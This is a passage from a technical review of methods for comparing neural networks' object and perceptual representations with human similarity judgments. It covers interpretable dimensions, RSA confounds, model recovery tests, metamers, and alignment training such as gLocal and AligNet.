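Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) used one version of this procedure in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*. Ten of the paper's authors each looked at 12 images that scored high on a dimension and wrote a label of one or two words. The lead authors then chose the final label. They acknowledge that each dimension combines several attributes and that they give only one interpretation of it.

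The word chosen to label a dimension can affect the conclusion. If the highest-scoring images are lettuce, moss and a fern, someone might call the dimension "green", which makes it visual, or "plant-related", which makes it semantic (about what things are or what they are for). Researchers then count the labels to describe how a system organises objects, so any preference among the labellers affects the result. The highest-scoring images also reveal little about the objects that score in the middle.

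Zheng and colleagues tried a less subjective check. They predicted each SPoSE dimension over 496 objects from 5,929 features, such as "is red" or "made of metal", that people had listed for other researchers in earlier work. The median correlation between a dimension and its prediction was 0.58, so the features explained about a third of the variance in a typical dimension. Some of the remaining variance may be noise, but a short label probably leaves out a good deal of what a dimension represents.

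Labels don't fit just anything, however. When Du and colleagues fitted SPoSE to random representations, the resulting dimensions had no interpretable meaning.

### People and a vision network under the same method

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) made the most direct comparison of people with a vision network in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, using the same method for both. They simulated 20 million odd-one-out choices from the activations of the image network VGG-16 and took 4.7 million human choices from THINGS. Using VICE, they found 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people. Twelve people labelled the dimensions, and two experts rated whether they were visual or semantic.

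Both embeddings contained semantic and visual dimensions, but the dimensions were mostly semantic in people and mostly visual in the network. Although VGG-16 was trained only to name the category of each photograph, it could evidently do so while relying heavily on colour, shape and texture. VGG-16 is an old design, though, and the balance may differ in networks trained on captions.

Mahner and colleagues tested their interpretations of the network's dimensions in three ways:

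- They used Grad-CAM, a method that marks the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, to see which regions drove each dimension.
- They used StyleGAN, an image generator, to produce new images with high values on a dimension, and checked whether these showed the property in the label.
- They altered photographs and measured whether the dimension's value changed as the label implied.

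Comparing the network's dimensions directly with the human ones revealed differences that the labels had hidden, even though the results had seemed to support the labels. One of the network's dimensions looked animal-related, yet cages and mesh also had high values on it. Someone who saw only the animals would have expected the network to represent an empty cage like any other metal object.

### The dimensions behind a language model's answers

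Du and colleagues applied SPoSE to ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, using the same 4.7 million THINGS triplets that people had judged. Gemini received the photographs. ChatGPT-3.5 could not accept images, so it received the objects' names with descriptions from sources such as dictionaries and Wikipedia. Both models had to name the odd one out and explain the choice. For each model, the researchers kept the 66 dimensions with the largest total values to match the number already found for people, so the equal number of dimensions is not evidence of similarity.

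| | ChatGPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the embedding on the system's own held-out choices (%) | 56.7 | 63.4 | 64.1 |
| Noise ceiling for those choices (%) | 65.1 | 73.8 | 67.2 |
| Correlation of predicted with measured similarities, 48 objects | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Dimensions that correlate above 0.4 with a human one | 31 of 66 | 42 of 66 | |
| Dimensions needed per object for 95–99% of full performance | 3–8 | 2–10 | 7–13 |

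The first three rows show how well each embedding describes its own system, not how well the models agree with people. Du and colleagues report that the embeddings reach 87.1%, 85.9% and 95.4% of the best possible accuracy. Counting only accuracy above chance, the figures are about 74%, 74% and 91%, so the 66 dimensions miss about a quarter of what is predictable in each model's choices. The best possible accuracy for the models is also surprisingly low, given that both ran on a setting that leaves almost no randomness in their answers.

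ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini shared dimensions with people for animals, food, electronics and transport. The models tended to have narrower categories, such as vegetables, headwear and livestock, where people had broader ones. People had dimensions for white, red and black that neither model had. A correlation of 0.4 is a lenient standard for calling dimensions alike, since one dimension then explains only 16% of the variance in the other. Du and colleagues also count 38 dimensions as shared by all three systems, but they require a correlation of only 0.2 for these, or 4% of the variance.

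An obvious explanation for ChatGPT-3.5's missing colour dimensions is that it read general descriptions of objects, while people saw photographs that showed each object's colour. Du and colleagues found that its choices became closer to people's when it read descriptions of the particular images. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of a broader limit. It compared models with human ratings of about 4,442 words and found that models trained without sensory experience captured features tied to the senses and movement less well than other features. Neither explanation works for Gemini, which saw the same photographs as people and had dimensions for roundness and graininess but none for particular colours. A model with no dimension for a property may still be able to detect it, since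 a missing dimension shows only that the property had little effect on these choices.

All of these dimensions come from answers, and a model's activations may have a different structure. Du and colleagues checked this with Qwen2-VL, an open model that accepts images. For the 48 objects, similarities based on its answers correlated 0.70 with human similarities, while those based on its activations correlated 0.42. The two sets from the model correlated only 0.38 with each other. The activations came from the part of the model that processes images, so later parts may account for some of the gap.

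### Matching a model's space to properties that people have rated

Naming the dimensions is easier when people have already rated the stimuli on known properties. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) used 360 photographs of rocks that had such ratings, 12 from each of 30 geological categories. They asked several vision-language models, which accept both images and text, to rate the similarity of all 64,620 pairs from 1 to 9. They then used multidimensional scaling to turn each model's ratings into an eight-dimensional map. For comparison, they built maps from the activations of image networks.

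They then used a Procrustes procedure to rotate each map towards human measurements and rescale its dimensions. Seven of the target dimensions were properties that people had rated directly. The eighth came from a human similarity map and seems to concern shape. The table gives the correlation on each dimension for three models.

| Dimension | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL (72 billion parameters) | ResNet-50 |
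|---|---|---|---|
| Lightness | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Grain size | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Rough or smooth texture | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Shininess | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Organisation | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Strength of colour | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Red or green hue | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.01 |
| Possibly shape | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.41 |

An overall correlation would have hidden the weak match on hue. GPT-4o's ratings did contain information about hue, because the hue correlation rose to 0.80 when the map had ten dimensions. Extra dimensions make any rotation easier to fit, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a rise across 360 photographs.

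Rescaling ignores how much weight each system gives a dimension. Sanders and colleagues consider this an advantage, since a model and a person may use the same properties but weight them differently, so that their dissimilarity matrices correlate poorly. But the weights still affect behaviour. In a separate experiment, people learned to sort 120 rocks into ten categories. The researchers predicted their answers with an established model of categorisation, which assumes that people are more likely to choose a category the closer a rock is to its known members. They used each map's own distances, without weights for individual dimensions. GPT-4o's map explained 89.5% of the variance in people's answers and Qwen's explained 75.7%, although Qwen's dimensions correlated slightly better on average with the human ones.

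The map built from human similarity ratings explained 83.5%, less than GPT-4o's. Sanders and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o gives a less noisy version of human perception, which is plausible because most pairs of rocks had only one or two human ratings. A human map based on more ratings might well have explained more than GPT-4o's, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4o captures human perception better than human ratings can. When the researchers added five more rated properties and let the weights vary, the gap nearly vanished (92.8% and 92.1%). The study also covers only rocks.

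### The same choices from different dimensions

Even a close match between dimensions can depend on which stimuli the researcher used. For example, a person might group objects by whether they are animals and whether they are metal, while a network groups them by whether they have fur and whether they are metal.

| Stimulus | Person: animal | Person: metal | Network: furry | Network: metal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
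| cat, dog, rabbit | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| hammer, spoon, kettle | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| frog | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| fur hat | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The first six stimuli form 20 triplets. In 18 of them, two objects come from one group and one from the other, and the person and the network pick the same odd one out. The other two triplets are ties for both. For the cat, the dog and the hammer, the similarity is 4 between the cat and the dog and 0 for the other two pairs, so the softmax gives the hammer a 0.96 probability of being the odd one out in both systems.

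Mahner and colleagues looked for the reasons behind such choices by removing one dimension at a time and measuring how much the probability changed. Removing "animal" from the person's embedding lowers the hammer's probability from 0.96 to 0.33, while removing "metal" doesn't change it. Removing "furry" from the network's embedding has the same effect as removing "animal" from the person's. Mahner and colleagues found real cases in which people and VGG-16 made the same choice because of different dimensions. Du and colleagues used the technique to explain disagreements. In one case, people relied on "red" and ChatGPT-3.5 on "protective".

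In the invented example, however, a researcher with only the first six stimuli could not discover the difference this way. "Animal" and "furry" have identical values for those stimuli, so they correlate perfectly, and anyone shown the cat, the dog and the rabbit would probably call both dimensions animal-related. The difference appears with new stimuli such as the cat, the frog and the fur hat, where the person picks the hat and the network picks the frog. The network gives the person's answer a probability of only 0.02, so its confidence is as high as when the two agreed.

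A large random sample may not reveal the problem either. If 1% of a collection were like the frog and another 1% like the fur hat, only about 6 in 10,000 random triplets would contain one of each. Even if people and the network made opposite choices on all of those triplets, odd-one-out accuracy would hardly change.

Sanders and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their study, since a match on a dimension such as grain size does not show that a model and a person are using the same visual evidence. But matched dimensions do help researchers choose new stimuli. The most useful are those with a high value on one system's dimension and a low value on the other's matching dimension, like the empty cages in Mahner and colleagues' comparison.

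## Checking whether a high score means shared representations

A network can make the same choices as people for different reasons, so a high score does not by itself show that the two share representations. Researchers have found several ways scores can mislead, and each suggests a check. One such check, model recovery, tests the scoring method. A researcher generates answers from a known model, scores every candidate model on them, and sees whether the known model scores highest. If the method often ranks the wrong model first, its ranking of models on human data is hard to trust.

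### Simulating participants with known networks

Avitan and Golan tested the linear probe in this way with 20 image networks of varied design and training. They went through four steps:

1. They fitted a full table of weights for each network to about 4.5 million human choices from THINGS, and made its simulated answers as variable as people's.
2. They chose one of these fitted networks as the generator and drew random triplets that were not in the human data. For each triplet they sampled one answer from the generator's probabilities, as if one participant had responded.
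3. They fitted all 20 networks, including the generator, to the simulated answers from scratch.
4. They compared the networks' accuracy on triplets of new images. Recovery succeeded if the generator came first.

They repeated this 30 times with each network as the generator, which gave 600 simulations for each amount of data. Guessing would identify the generator 5% of the time. With a few thousand training triplets, the generator came first in fewer than 20% of simulations, and with 100,000 in fewer than half. Even with 4.2 million, the rate stayed below 80%.

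Published comparisons often use less data than that. Muttenthaler and colleagues, for example, had about 433,000 triplets for each probe, so small differences between the networks' probed scores are weak evidence about which network is more human-like.

More candidates make the problem worse. When Avitan and Golan added ten networks, most of them trained on images with captions, recovery levelled off near 70%. The method also had trouble with broader questions. With 4.2 million triplets, it identified the generator's type of training (labels, images alone, or images with text) in 73.7% of simulations. It distinguished convolutional networks, which process an image through small local filters, from vision transformers, which relate patches across the whole image, in about 70% of simulations, compared with roughly 50% for guessing.

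### Why the right network loses

The generator can lose because the researchers discard its original table of weights and estimate it again from noisy choices about a subset of the images. This can happen even though the generator is the only candidate certain to have a table that reproduces its own answers exactly. Differences in the number of weights don't explain the failures. When Avitan and Golan reduced every network to 500 principal components, so that all the tables had the same size, recovery did not improve.

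A better explanation is how much the probe has to change a network's representations. This shift is one minus the correlation between the network's dissimilarity matrices before and after fitting to human choices. It was 0.17 for a version of CLIP built on ResNet-50 and 0.62 for Inception-ResNet-V2. Before fitting, the matrices of different networks typically correlated between 0.2 and 0.5. Fitting them all to the same human judgments made them much more alike.

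This gives an advantage to a network whose representations start out close to people's. All the simulated answers come from networks that the probe has already made more human-like, so CLIP needs only a small adjustment to predict any of them. Inception-ResNet-V2 has to relearn a large change even to predict its own answers, while the penalty on the weights pulls it back towards its original arrangement. The method mistakenly picked CLIP more often than any other network. In a regression over all pairs of networks, the network that generated the answers had a larger lead over a rival when the rival's shift was larger (a standardised coefficient of 0.495), and a smaller lead when its own shift was larger.

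The regression also linked poor recovery to the generator's effective dimensionality after fitting. This is an estimate of how many directions a representation really uses:

ED = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where each λ is the variance along one principal component. Two components with equal variance give an ED of 2. If their variances are 10 and 1, the ED is 121/101, or about 1.2, because nearly all the variation lies along one direction. After fitting, the ED was about 16 for CLIP and 218 for EfficientNet B7, which the method often failed to recover. The coefficient was −0.455, so generators with more dimensions had smaller leads. This may be because the probe has to learn more directions from the same number of noisy answers. The evidence for this cause is weaker than for the shift, however. When Avitan and Golan used a different estimate of dimensionality, its effect was not significant,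 while that of the shift remained.

### What a more flexible fit costs

A natural response is to fit less, because a network is unlikely to get a high zero-shot score by accident. The table shows how well the 20 networks predicted real human choices with different amounts of fitting.

| What the researchers fitted | Average accuracy (%) | Lowest and highest (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (zero-shot) | 43.2 | 36.9, 53.7 |
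| One weight for each unit | 49.4 | 39.9, 55.8 |
| A table that reduces the units to 30 dimensions | 55.7 | 51.2, 59.4 |
| A full table of weights | 55.5 | 50.7, 59.6 |

Full fitting raised the average by 12 points but narrowed the gap between the best and worst networks from 17 points to 9. Avitan and Golan found the same trade-off when they repeated the recovery test with different amounts of fitting, with more flexible fits predicting people better but identifying the generator less reliably. Some of the flexibility also seems to bring no benefit, since 30 dimensions did as well as the full table.

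They don't conclude that researchers should stop fitting. Even a network that processes images much as people do will probably weight some features differently from people before fitting, and people also differ from one another. Accurate prediction is also useful in itself, for example in a brain-computer interface, where it doesn't matter whether the network works like a brain. A probe that predicts 60% of choices about new photographs is just as accurate whether or not it would pass a recovery test. The test matters when someone concludes from those predictions that one network is a better model of human representation than another.

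Avitan and Golan also caution that their recovery rates apply only to their set of networks and the THINGS task, and they can't say how severe the trade-off is for brain recordings. They describe an earlier study by Han and colleagues in which CKA always ranked the correct network design first when it was among the candidates, and cross-validated regression did so for most designs. But that study used noiseless activations in place of brain data. When Han and colleagues removed the correct design from the candidates, CKA did not distinguish well between convolutional networks and transformers. The correct design is always missing in comparisons with people, because no candidate is a human brain. Passing a recovery test is therefore necessary for a trustworthy comparison, but not enough.

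### How one pixel can produce a high RSA score

Zero-shot scores avoid flexible fitting, but they are as vulnerable as any other score to stimuli whose features vary together, like greenness and being an animal in the earlier example. In *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) tested how severe this problem can be.

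To produce a high RSA score, a confounding feature has to reproduce the distances people see between categories as well as predict the category of each picture. Suppose every picture of a cat has a bright pixel in column 1, every dog in column 2, every ship in column 8 and every aeroplane in column 10. A network that registers only the pixel's column places cats 1 unit from dogs and 9 from aeroplanes, roughly as people would. If the pixels for dogs and aeroplanes swapped columns, the network could still label every picture correctly, but it would place cats next to aeroplanes.

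Dujmović and colleagues built a similar case with real networks:

1. They trained a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and measured how far apart it placed the categories.
2. They chose ten positions on the image so that the distances between them followed the distances between the categories in that network.
3. They added one pixel to every photograph, at the position for its category, and trained another VGG-16 on the altered photographs.
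4. They tested both networks on photographs with and without the pixel, and compared their last convolutional layers with RSA.

The network trained on altered photographs relied on the pixel. It labelled new photographs perfectly when the pixel was present and was near chance when it was absent. The network trained on ordinary photographs ignored the pixel and did equally well with or without it. Yet the RSA score between the two networks was close to the score between two normally trained networks when the photographs contained the pixel, and low when they didn't.

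The two networks might have had similar representations in that layer and differed only in how they turned them into labels. To test this, the researchers trained other networks with the pixels in positions that either did not follow the original distances or reversed them. These networks also labelled the altered photographs perfectly, but their RSA scores were much lower. The high score therefore depended on how the pixels were arranged.

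Dujmović and colleagues got the same result with brain data. They added a small patch to images that other researchers had shown to macaques, and positioned the patches so that the distances between them followed the distances between the responses to those images in the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex. A network that relied entirely on the patch matched the monkey data as well as a network trained on ImageNet and the same images without patches.

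These positions were tailored to the data, and a natural feature may seem unlikely to follow a brain's distances so closely. The researchers therefore ran a final simulation using only the category structure of a well-known set of pictures. They put the pixels for animate things closer to one another than to those for inanimate things, and the pixels for faces closer to one another than to those for bodies. A network trained to use these pixels matched human inferior temporal cortex as well as a normally trained network did. When they placed each category's pixel at random, the match was significantly worse. Colour and texture may follow the same hierarchy in ordinary photographs, since cats and dogs resemble each other in both more than they resemble ships.

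Dujmović and colleagues inserted the confounds into their simulations themselves, and they acknowledge that they cannot tell whether similar confounds account for any published score. But a researcher who claims that a network uses the same features as people should try to rule them out.

Some philosophers and psychologists would reject the criticism because they think a representation gets its meaning from its relations to other representations in the same system. Two systems with the same distances between representations would then represent things alike by definition. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the score still depends on the stimuli. Their two VGG-16 networks would count as having similar representations when the pixel is present and different ones when it is absent. Even on this view, a claim of similarity would have to state the stimuli it covers.

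They also recommend combining RSA with other measures, which can help when the measures have different weaknesses. But they note that confounded stimuli also affect regression and classification, so adding measures won't help much if they all use the same photographs. A more direct check is a controlled experiment that separates the features, as removing the pixel did here.

### Features that matter equally but vary unequally

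RSA can also mislead when no features are confounded, if two systems represent the same features with different strengths. The earlier example, with signals carried by 99 neurons or by one, was artificial, but ordinary training produces similar imbalances, as Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) found in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*.

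In their simplest experiment, a small network received 32 zeros and ones and had to report two features. The easy feature was the value of one input. The hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd, so that inputs of 1, 0, 1 and 1 gave a "yes". After training, the network reported both features perfectly for new inputs, but the easy feature explained far more of the variance in its last hidden layer.

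A researcher who looked only at the strongest parts of the representation would miss the hard feature. With only the two strongest principal components, the network identified the easy feature perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one, which needed at least four. The network still used this weaker signal. When Lampinen and colleagues shifted the activations along the hard feature's direction, they could reverse the network's answers about that feature without changing its answers about the easy one.

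Part of the imbalance comes from the order of learning. Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap, though the easy feature still dominated. Features present in 10% of the training examples also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in half of them, even though the network learned both perfectly. *Representation biases* (2025) identifies another cause. The natural representations of a linear feature, such as the value of one input, are all equivalent up to a linear transformation, but those of a nonlinear feature can differ by more than that. Two networks may therefore compute the same hard feature through different intermediate steps and arrange the stimuli differently in their representations.

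When some features have more variance than others, RSA can understate or overstate how much two networks share. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on different pairs of features and compared them with RSA. Two networks that both computed odd-or-even features could look less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy features. The results were similar with Euclidean and cosine distances. RSA can also overstate similarity. Suppose two networks share an easy feature with a variance of 4, and each also has its own hard feature with a variance of 1. If the features are independent and have similarly shaped distributions, the correlation between the networks' squared distances is 4²/(4² + 1²), or 0.94, although the networks share only one of their two features.

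No simple rule can correct for this bias, because its direction varies. When networks had to report the colour, texture and shape of a single object, one type of convolutional network represented colour most strongly, as expected, since colour was easiest to learn. But ResNets represented shape most strongly, even though they learned it last. Some combinations of training settings also slightly favoured the hard feature. Most of these experiments used small networks and artificial data, although *Representation biases* reports that other researchers have seen similar biases in larger models trained on more natural data.

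However, a feature's strength arguably counts as part of the representation, because it can affect what a system learns next. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on a network's representations to predict a label that both the easy and the hard feature predicted equally well. When both were highly predictive, the classifiers relied more on the easy feature. It is therefore reasonable for RSA scores to reflect differences in strength, but a score alone, whether low or high, doesn't show whether two systems compute the same things.

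Regression has this problem too, because its score also depends on how strong each feature is in the system being predicted. If most of the variance in a brain recording comes from simple features, a network can predict most of it while missing the complex features. Lampinen and colleagues raise this possibility only as speculation, because brains may have different biases from networks. When the features are known, reporting how well a network matches people on each one is safer than relying on the overall score.

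### Images that only the network recognises

People recognise a cat in many poses and kinds of light, so their recognition is invariant to some differences between images. A network needs invariances too, but it may ignore differences that people rely on. Suppose a layer had only one unit, which added the brightnesses of two pixels. It would give the same value, 4, for images with brightnesses of (3, 1) and (1, 3), and no later layer could tell them apart. Two physically different stimuli that a system processes as equivalent are called metamers, a term from research on colour vision.

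In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) used metamers to test whether networks share human invariances. To make each metamer, they recorded a network's activations at one layer for a natural image, then repeatedly adjusted the pixels of a random noise image, without changing the network, until the noise image produced nearly the same activations. They accepted the result only if the network gave both images the same label and their activations matched much more closely than those of randomly chosen pairs of training images.

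People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. If a network ignored only differences that don't matter to people, they should recognise its metamer of a cat as a cat. This test is fairly lenient, since a metamer can look different from the original photograph and still pass if people recognise what it shows.

People recognised metamers less accurately when they came from later layers. Accuracy was near chance (about 6%) for the last layers, where many of the images looked like noise. The first experiment used five standard networks, three of which ranked first, second and fourth at the time on a benchmark for predicting neural responses. A high score on brain data therefore did not mean that a network had human-like invariances. Results were similar for five networks trained on larger datasets, for networks trained without labels, and for two speech networks, whose late-layer metamers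 people mostly could not recognise as words.

Adversarial training, in which the training images include small changes designed to make the network give a wrong label, can reduce the mismatch. Feather and colleagues found that people recognised metamers from adversarially trained networks more often than those from standard networks, though still not reliably for late layers. Training with random changes of the same size did not have this benefit. It is unclear whether greater resistance to adversarial changes explains the benefit, because it did not significantly predict how recognisable the metamers were across a larger set of adversarially trained networks (a correlation of 0.31).

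People also found a network's metamers easier to recognise when other networks could recognise them. This suggests that much of the mismatch comes from peculiarities of individual networks rather than from invariances that the task requires. Researchers can therefore test metamers on other networks as a preliminary check before recruiting participants. *MAME* describes a later method that uses human feedback to guide the search for metamers.

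These noise-like images count against the stronger claim that a network and people share representations, because shared representations should also agree on images that researchers did not think to include. They don't contradict a finding that the two group ordinary photographs alike, and people are unlikely to see such images outside a laboratory. The test can detect differences that people notice but that don't change the network's representation, but not the reverse. Feather and colleagues therefore treat recognisable metamers as necessary, but not sufficient, for a network to reproduce human perception.

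### Testing where the candidates disagree

Metamers test one network at a time. To compare two networks, a researcher can look for controversial stimuli, which are stimuli for which the networks predict different human answers. The cat, the frog and the fur hat in the previous section formed such a triplet. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte introduced the term "controversial stimuli" in a 2020 paper on comparing neural networks as models of human cognition. Golan and other colleagues later applied the idea to judgments of faces.

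To use the method with triplets, a researcher fits each candidate to existing human data and computes its choice probabilities for many new triplets. The researcher then shows people only the triplets for which the candidates assign high probability to different items.

Testing people only on controversial triplets, where two networks give different answers, can reduce the number of triplets needed to compare the networks. Suppose two networks give the same answer on 90% of random triplets. On the other 10%, people choose network A's answer 60% of the time, network B's 30% of the time, and neither 10% of the time. The overall difference in accuracy is then only 0.1 × (0.60 − 0.30), or 3 percentage points, and it takes about 400 random triplets for the expected difference to be twice its standard error. On controversial triplets alone, the difference is 30 points, and about 36 triplets are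 enough.

Avitan and Golan recommend such stimuli so that researchers can keep flexible fitting and still tell networks apart. They argue that better sampling matters at least as much as more data. However, their simulations for THINGS drew triplets at random, so they don't show how much controversial triplets would improve recovery there. Avitan and Golan also suggest testing on images outside the range used for fitting, and restricting the probe, for example by not allowing negative values, so that features can't cancel each other out.

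In the example, network A's 60% accuracy on controversial triplets, which were chosen because the networks disagree about them, doesn't measure its accuracy on ordinary ones. The result also shows only that A did better than the other network tested. If people had sided with neither network most of the time, A might still have beaten B, but both would have been poor models. Nor can the comparison reveal a weakness that both networks share, because they would give the same wrong answer and the researcher would discard the triplet.

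### A checklist for reading a published score

- **Fitting.** Did the researchers fit anything to human data? If so, look for the zero-shot score as well, and make sure that they tested the fit on new images.
- **Recovery.** If the paper ranks networks, did the researchers run a recovery test with those candidates, that measure and that amount of data? Without one, treat small differences as ties.
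- **Confounds.** Which simpler features, such as colour, texture or background, vary together with the one the paper discusses? Look for a test that separates them.
- **Variance.** Could one or two strong features account for most of the score? Look for results on weaker features that matter to the claim.
- **Invariances.** Can people recognise the images that the network treats as equivalent to a familiar one?
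- **Disagreement.** Did the researchers test stimuli on which the candidates predict different answers, and how often did people agree with none of them?
- **Wording.** Accuracy on new images is enough to support "predicts people's choices", but "represents objects as people do" also needs evidence from the other checks.

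## Raising similarity through training

A linear probe changes how researchers read a network without changing the network's behaviour. To make the network use human-like similarities in other tasks, such as labelling photographs, researchers can add a transformation after it and leave its weights fixed, or they can retrain the weights. They can also train a network on a task that involves no similarity judgments and see whether human-like similarities emerge.

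### Adding a transformation without losing detail

Standard training only loosely constrains the broad arrangement of a network's representations. A network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories must distinguish tabby cats from raccoons, but the task doesn't require it to represent tabbies as closer to other cats than to raccoons. In *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) tried to correct the broad arrangement using human choices from THINGS. They then tested the adjusted representations on few-shot learning, in which a classifier learns each category from a few labelled photographs, and on anomaly detection, which means identifying images that don't belong to a familiar kind.

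Their simplest attempt, the "naive transform", was a linear probe with the usual penalty on large weights. It made performance on these tasks worse. To see what had changed, they compared the nearest neighbour of each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs in a version of CLIP before and after the transformation. It stayed the same for only 12.2% of the photographs.

Much of this damage comes from the THINGS data. Three random objects are usually unrelated, so people's choices mostly reflect broad categories such as animals or food. A probe can predict those choices without distinguishing one breed of dog from another, and the penalty pushes any weight that doesn't help prediction towards zero.

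The researchers' solution, gLocal, fits the transformation by minimising

(1 − α) · L_global + α · L_local + λ · R(W).

L_global is the average of −log p(the person's choice), as in an ordinary probe. R(W), the penalty that Avitan and Golan also used, pulls the transformation towards one that leaves the network's arrangement unchanged. L_local helps preserve near neighbours. A softmax turns each ImageNet photograph's similarities with all the others into probabilities, before and after the transformation, and L_local grows as the two sets diverge. The value of α sets the balance between matching people and preserving detail.

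Suppose a photograph of a tabby has a similarity of 0.9 with another tabby, 0.8 with a Siamese cat and 0.2 with a truck. At a temperature of 0.1, the softmax gives these three photographs probabilities of about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.0007. If the transformation lowers the truck's similarity to −0.5, L_local rises only from 0.587 to 0.591. If it instead swaps the similarities of the other tabby and the Siamese, L_local rises to 1.05. L_local therefore barely restricts how the transformation moves dissimilar photographs, but it heavily penalizes changing the order of similar ones.

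With gLocal, 76.3% of photographs kept the same nearest neighbour. Most of this was due to the regularizer R(W), since 73.7% kept theirs without the local term. The ten strongest principal components of the new representation resembled those of the naive transform, while the weaker ones stayed closer to the original network's. Few-shot learning and anomaly detection improved substantially, and agreement with people was only slightly lower than with the naive transform.

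### Retraining the network with AligNet

A linear transformation can only reweight and mix what a network already represents. Retraining the whole network can change more, but it needs more varied data than judgments of 1,854 photographs. In the AligNet study, which appeared in *Nature* in November 2025, Muttenthaler and colleagues got around this by building a model of human judgments and using it to label millions of new triplets. They went through five steps:

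1. They took SigLIP-So400m, a network trained on photographs with captions, as the teacher and fitted a linear transformation to THINGS. The targets were the probabilities that VICE assigns to each possible answer, which reflect how divided people would be. The teacher's odd-one-out accuracy rose from 44.2% to 61.7%, against a noise ceiling that they put at 66.67%.
2. They used the transformed teacher to embed about 1.28 million ImageNet photographs and sorted them into 500 clusters of similar images.
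3. They drew 10 million triplets, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another. Using more triplets brought no further benefit on other tasks.
4. They recorded the teacher's probability for each of the three possible answers. These are called soft labels, because they express a degree of preference rather than a single choice.
5. They retrained other networks, the students, to give the same probabilities. A penalty kept each student's weights close to their original values.

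The last step, distillation, minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence for each triplet. This is the sum of p · log(p/q) over the three answers, where p is the teacher's probability and q the student's. If the teacher's probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a student with the same probabilities has a divergence of zero, one with 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has about 0.09, and one with 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has about 0.59. All three students would choose the same answer, but the overconfident one gets the largest penalty.

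After retraining, the students tended to represent photographs from the same broad category closer together and those from different categories farther apart. In one network trained on labels, for example, lizards had been close to some plants and fruits, which shared their texture, colour or background. After retraining, they were closer to other animals. The students also became more like one another, as the networks in Avitan and Golan's study did after fitting to the same human choices.

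### How much the human judgments contribute

A student might improve just because it copies a better network. To measure this effect, Muttenthaler and colleagues trained control students, called UnaligNet, from the same teacher without the transformation fitted to human judgments. The table shows the percentage of matches with the human majority on the coarse triplets from Levels, each of which combines three different categories. The "linear only" column shows the results after fitting a transformation to each frozen student by the method used for the teacher.

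| Student | How it originally trained | Original | Control | Linear only | AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet labels | 36.1 | 56.2 | 41.0 | 67.7 |
| ViT-L | ImageNet labels | 35.5 | 57.8 | 41.8 | 68.6 |
| CapPa | writing captions | 43.0 | 53.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| DINOv1 | photographs alone | 52.4 | 55.9 | 57.8 | 65.7 |
| DINOv2 | photographs alone | 57.4 | 49.4 | 66.1 | 68.6 |
| SigLIP | matching photographs to captions | 46.9 | 51.7 | 68.2 | 68.5 |

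ViT-B gained 32 points with AligNet and 20 with the control, so most of its improvement came from copying a teacher that had not been fitted to human similarity judgments. DINOv2 got worse when it copied that same teacher, so its whole gain depended on the human data. Across the students in the table, AligNet scored 10 to 19 points higher than the control, and this difference is a better estimate of what the judgments added than the full gain is.

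Retraining also had little advantage over a linear transformation for the two networks that had learned from captions. CapPa did slightly better with the transformation alone. ViT-B and ViT-L gained about 27 points more from retraining than from the transformation.

On fine triplets, which show three photographs from one category, the human data made much less difference. The gap between AligNet and the control was 2 to 7 points for the students in the table and only 0.1 for ViT-S, a smaller network trained on labels. This makes sense because the THINGS judgments contain little information about differences within a category.

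Muttenthaler and colleagues also recruited people to judge triplets on which AligNet and the control disagreed. They report that every participant agreed more often with AligNet, and that the control relied more on superficial features of style. Because the result held for every participant, it can't come from a few people with unusually strong agreement. But the test only included triplets on which the models disagreed, so it doesn't show how often either would match a person on ordinary triplets.

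### Why a model can beat the people it learned from

Every AligNet student matched the human majority on at least 65% of coarse triplets, while people matched one another on 61.92%. But each person was compared with the majority of four other people, and each model with the majority of all five.

Suppose that on every triplet 60% of people would choose one item and 20% would choose each of the others. A model that always picks the most popular item would match the majority of five people about 77% of the time, with ties broken at random. One person would match the majority of four others only about 49% of the time, partly because that person picks an unpopular item on two triplets out of five. The model scores higher because it always gives the typical answer, not because it judges similarity better than people do. On THINGS, which is scored against individual answers, the AligNet students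 reached about 59% to 63%, below the noise ceiling.

The students' uncertainty also became more human-like. People's response times, a sign of their uncertainty, had a median of 2.04 seconds when two photographs came from one category and the third from another, and 3.25 seconds for coarse triplets. Muttenthaler and colleagues measured a model's uncertainty by how evenly it spread its probabilities over the three answers. On coarse triplets, the correlation between this uncertainty and response time was between −0.01 and 0.18 before retraining. Afterwards it was 0.48 to 0.51 according to the paper's main text, but close to 0.4 according to the supplement. The correlation generally rose for the control versions too, but by less, and it fell for DINOv2.

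### Teaching multimodal models to give reasons

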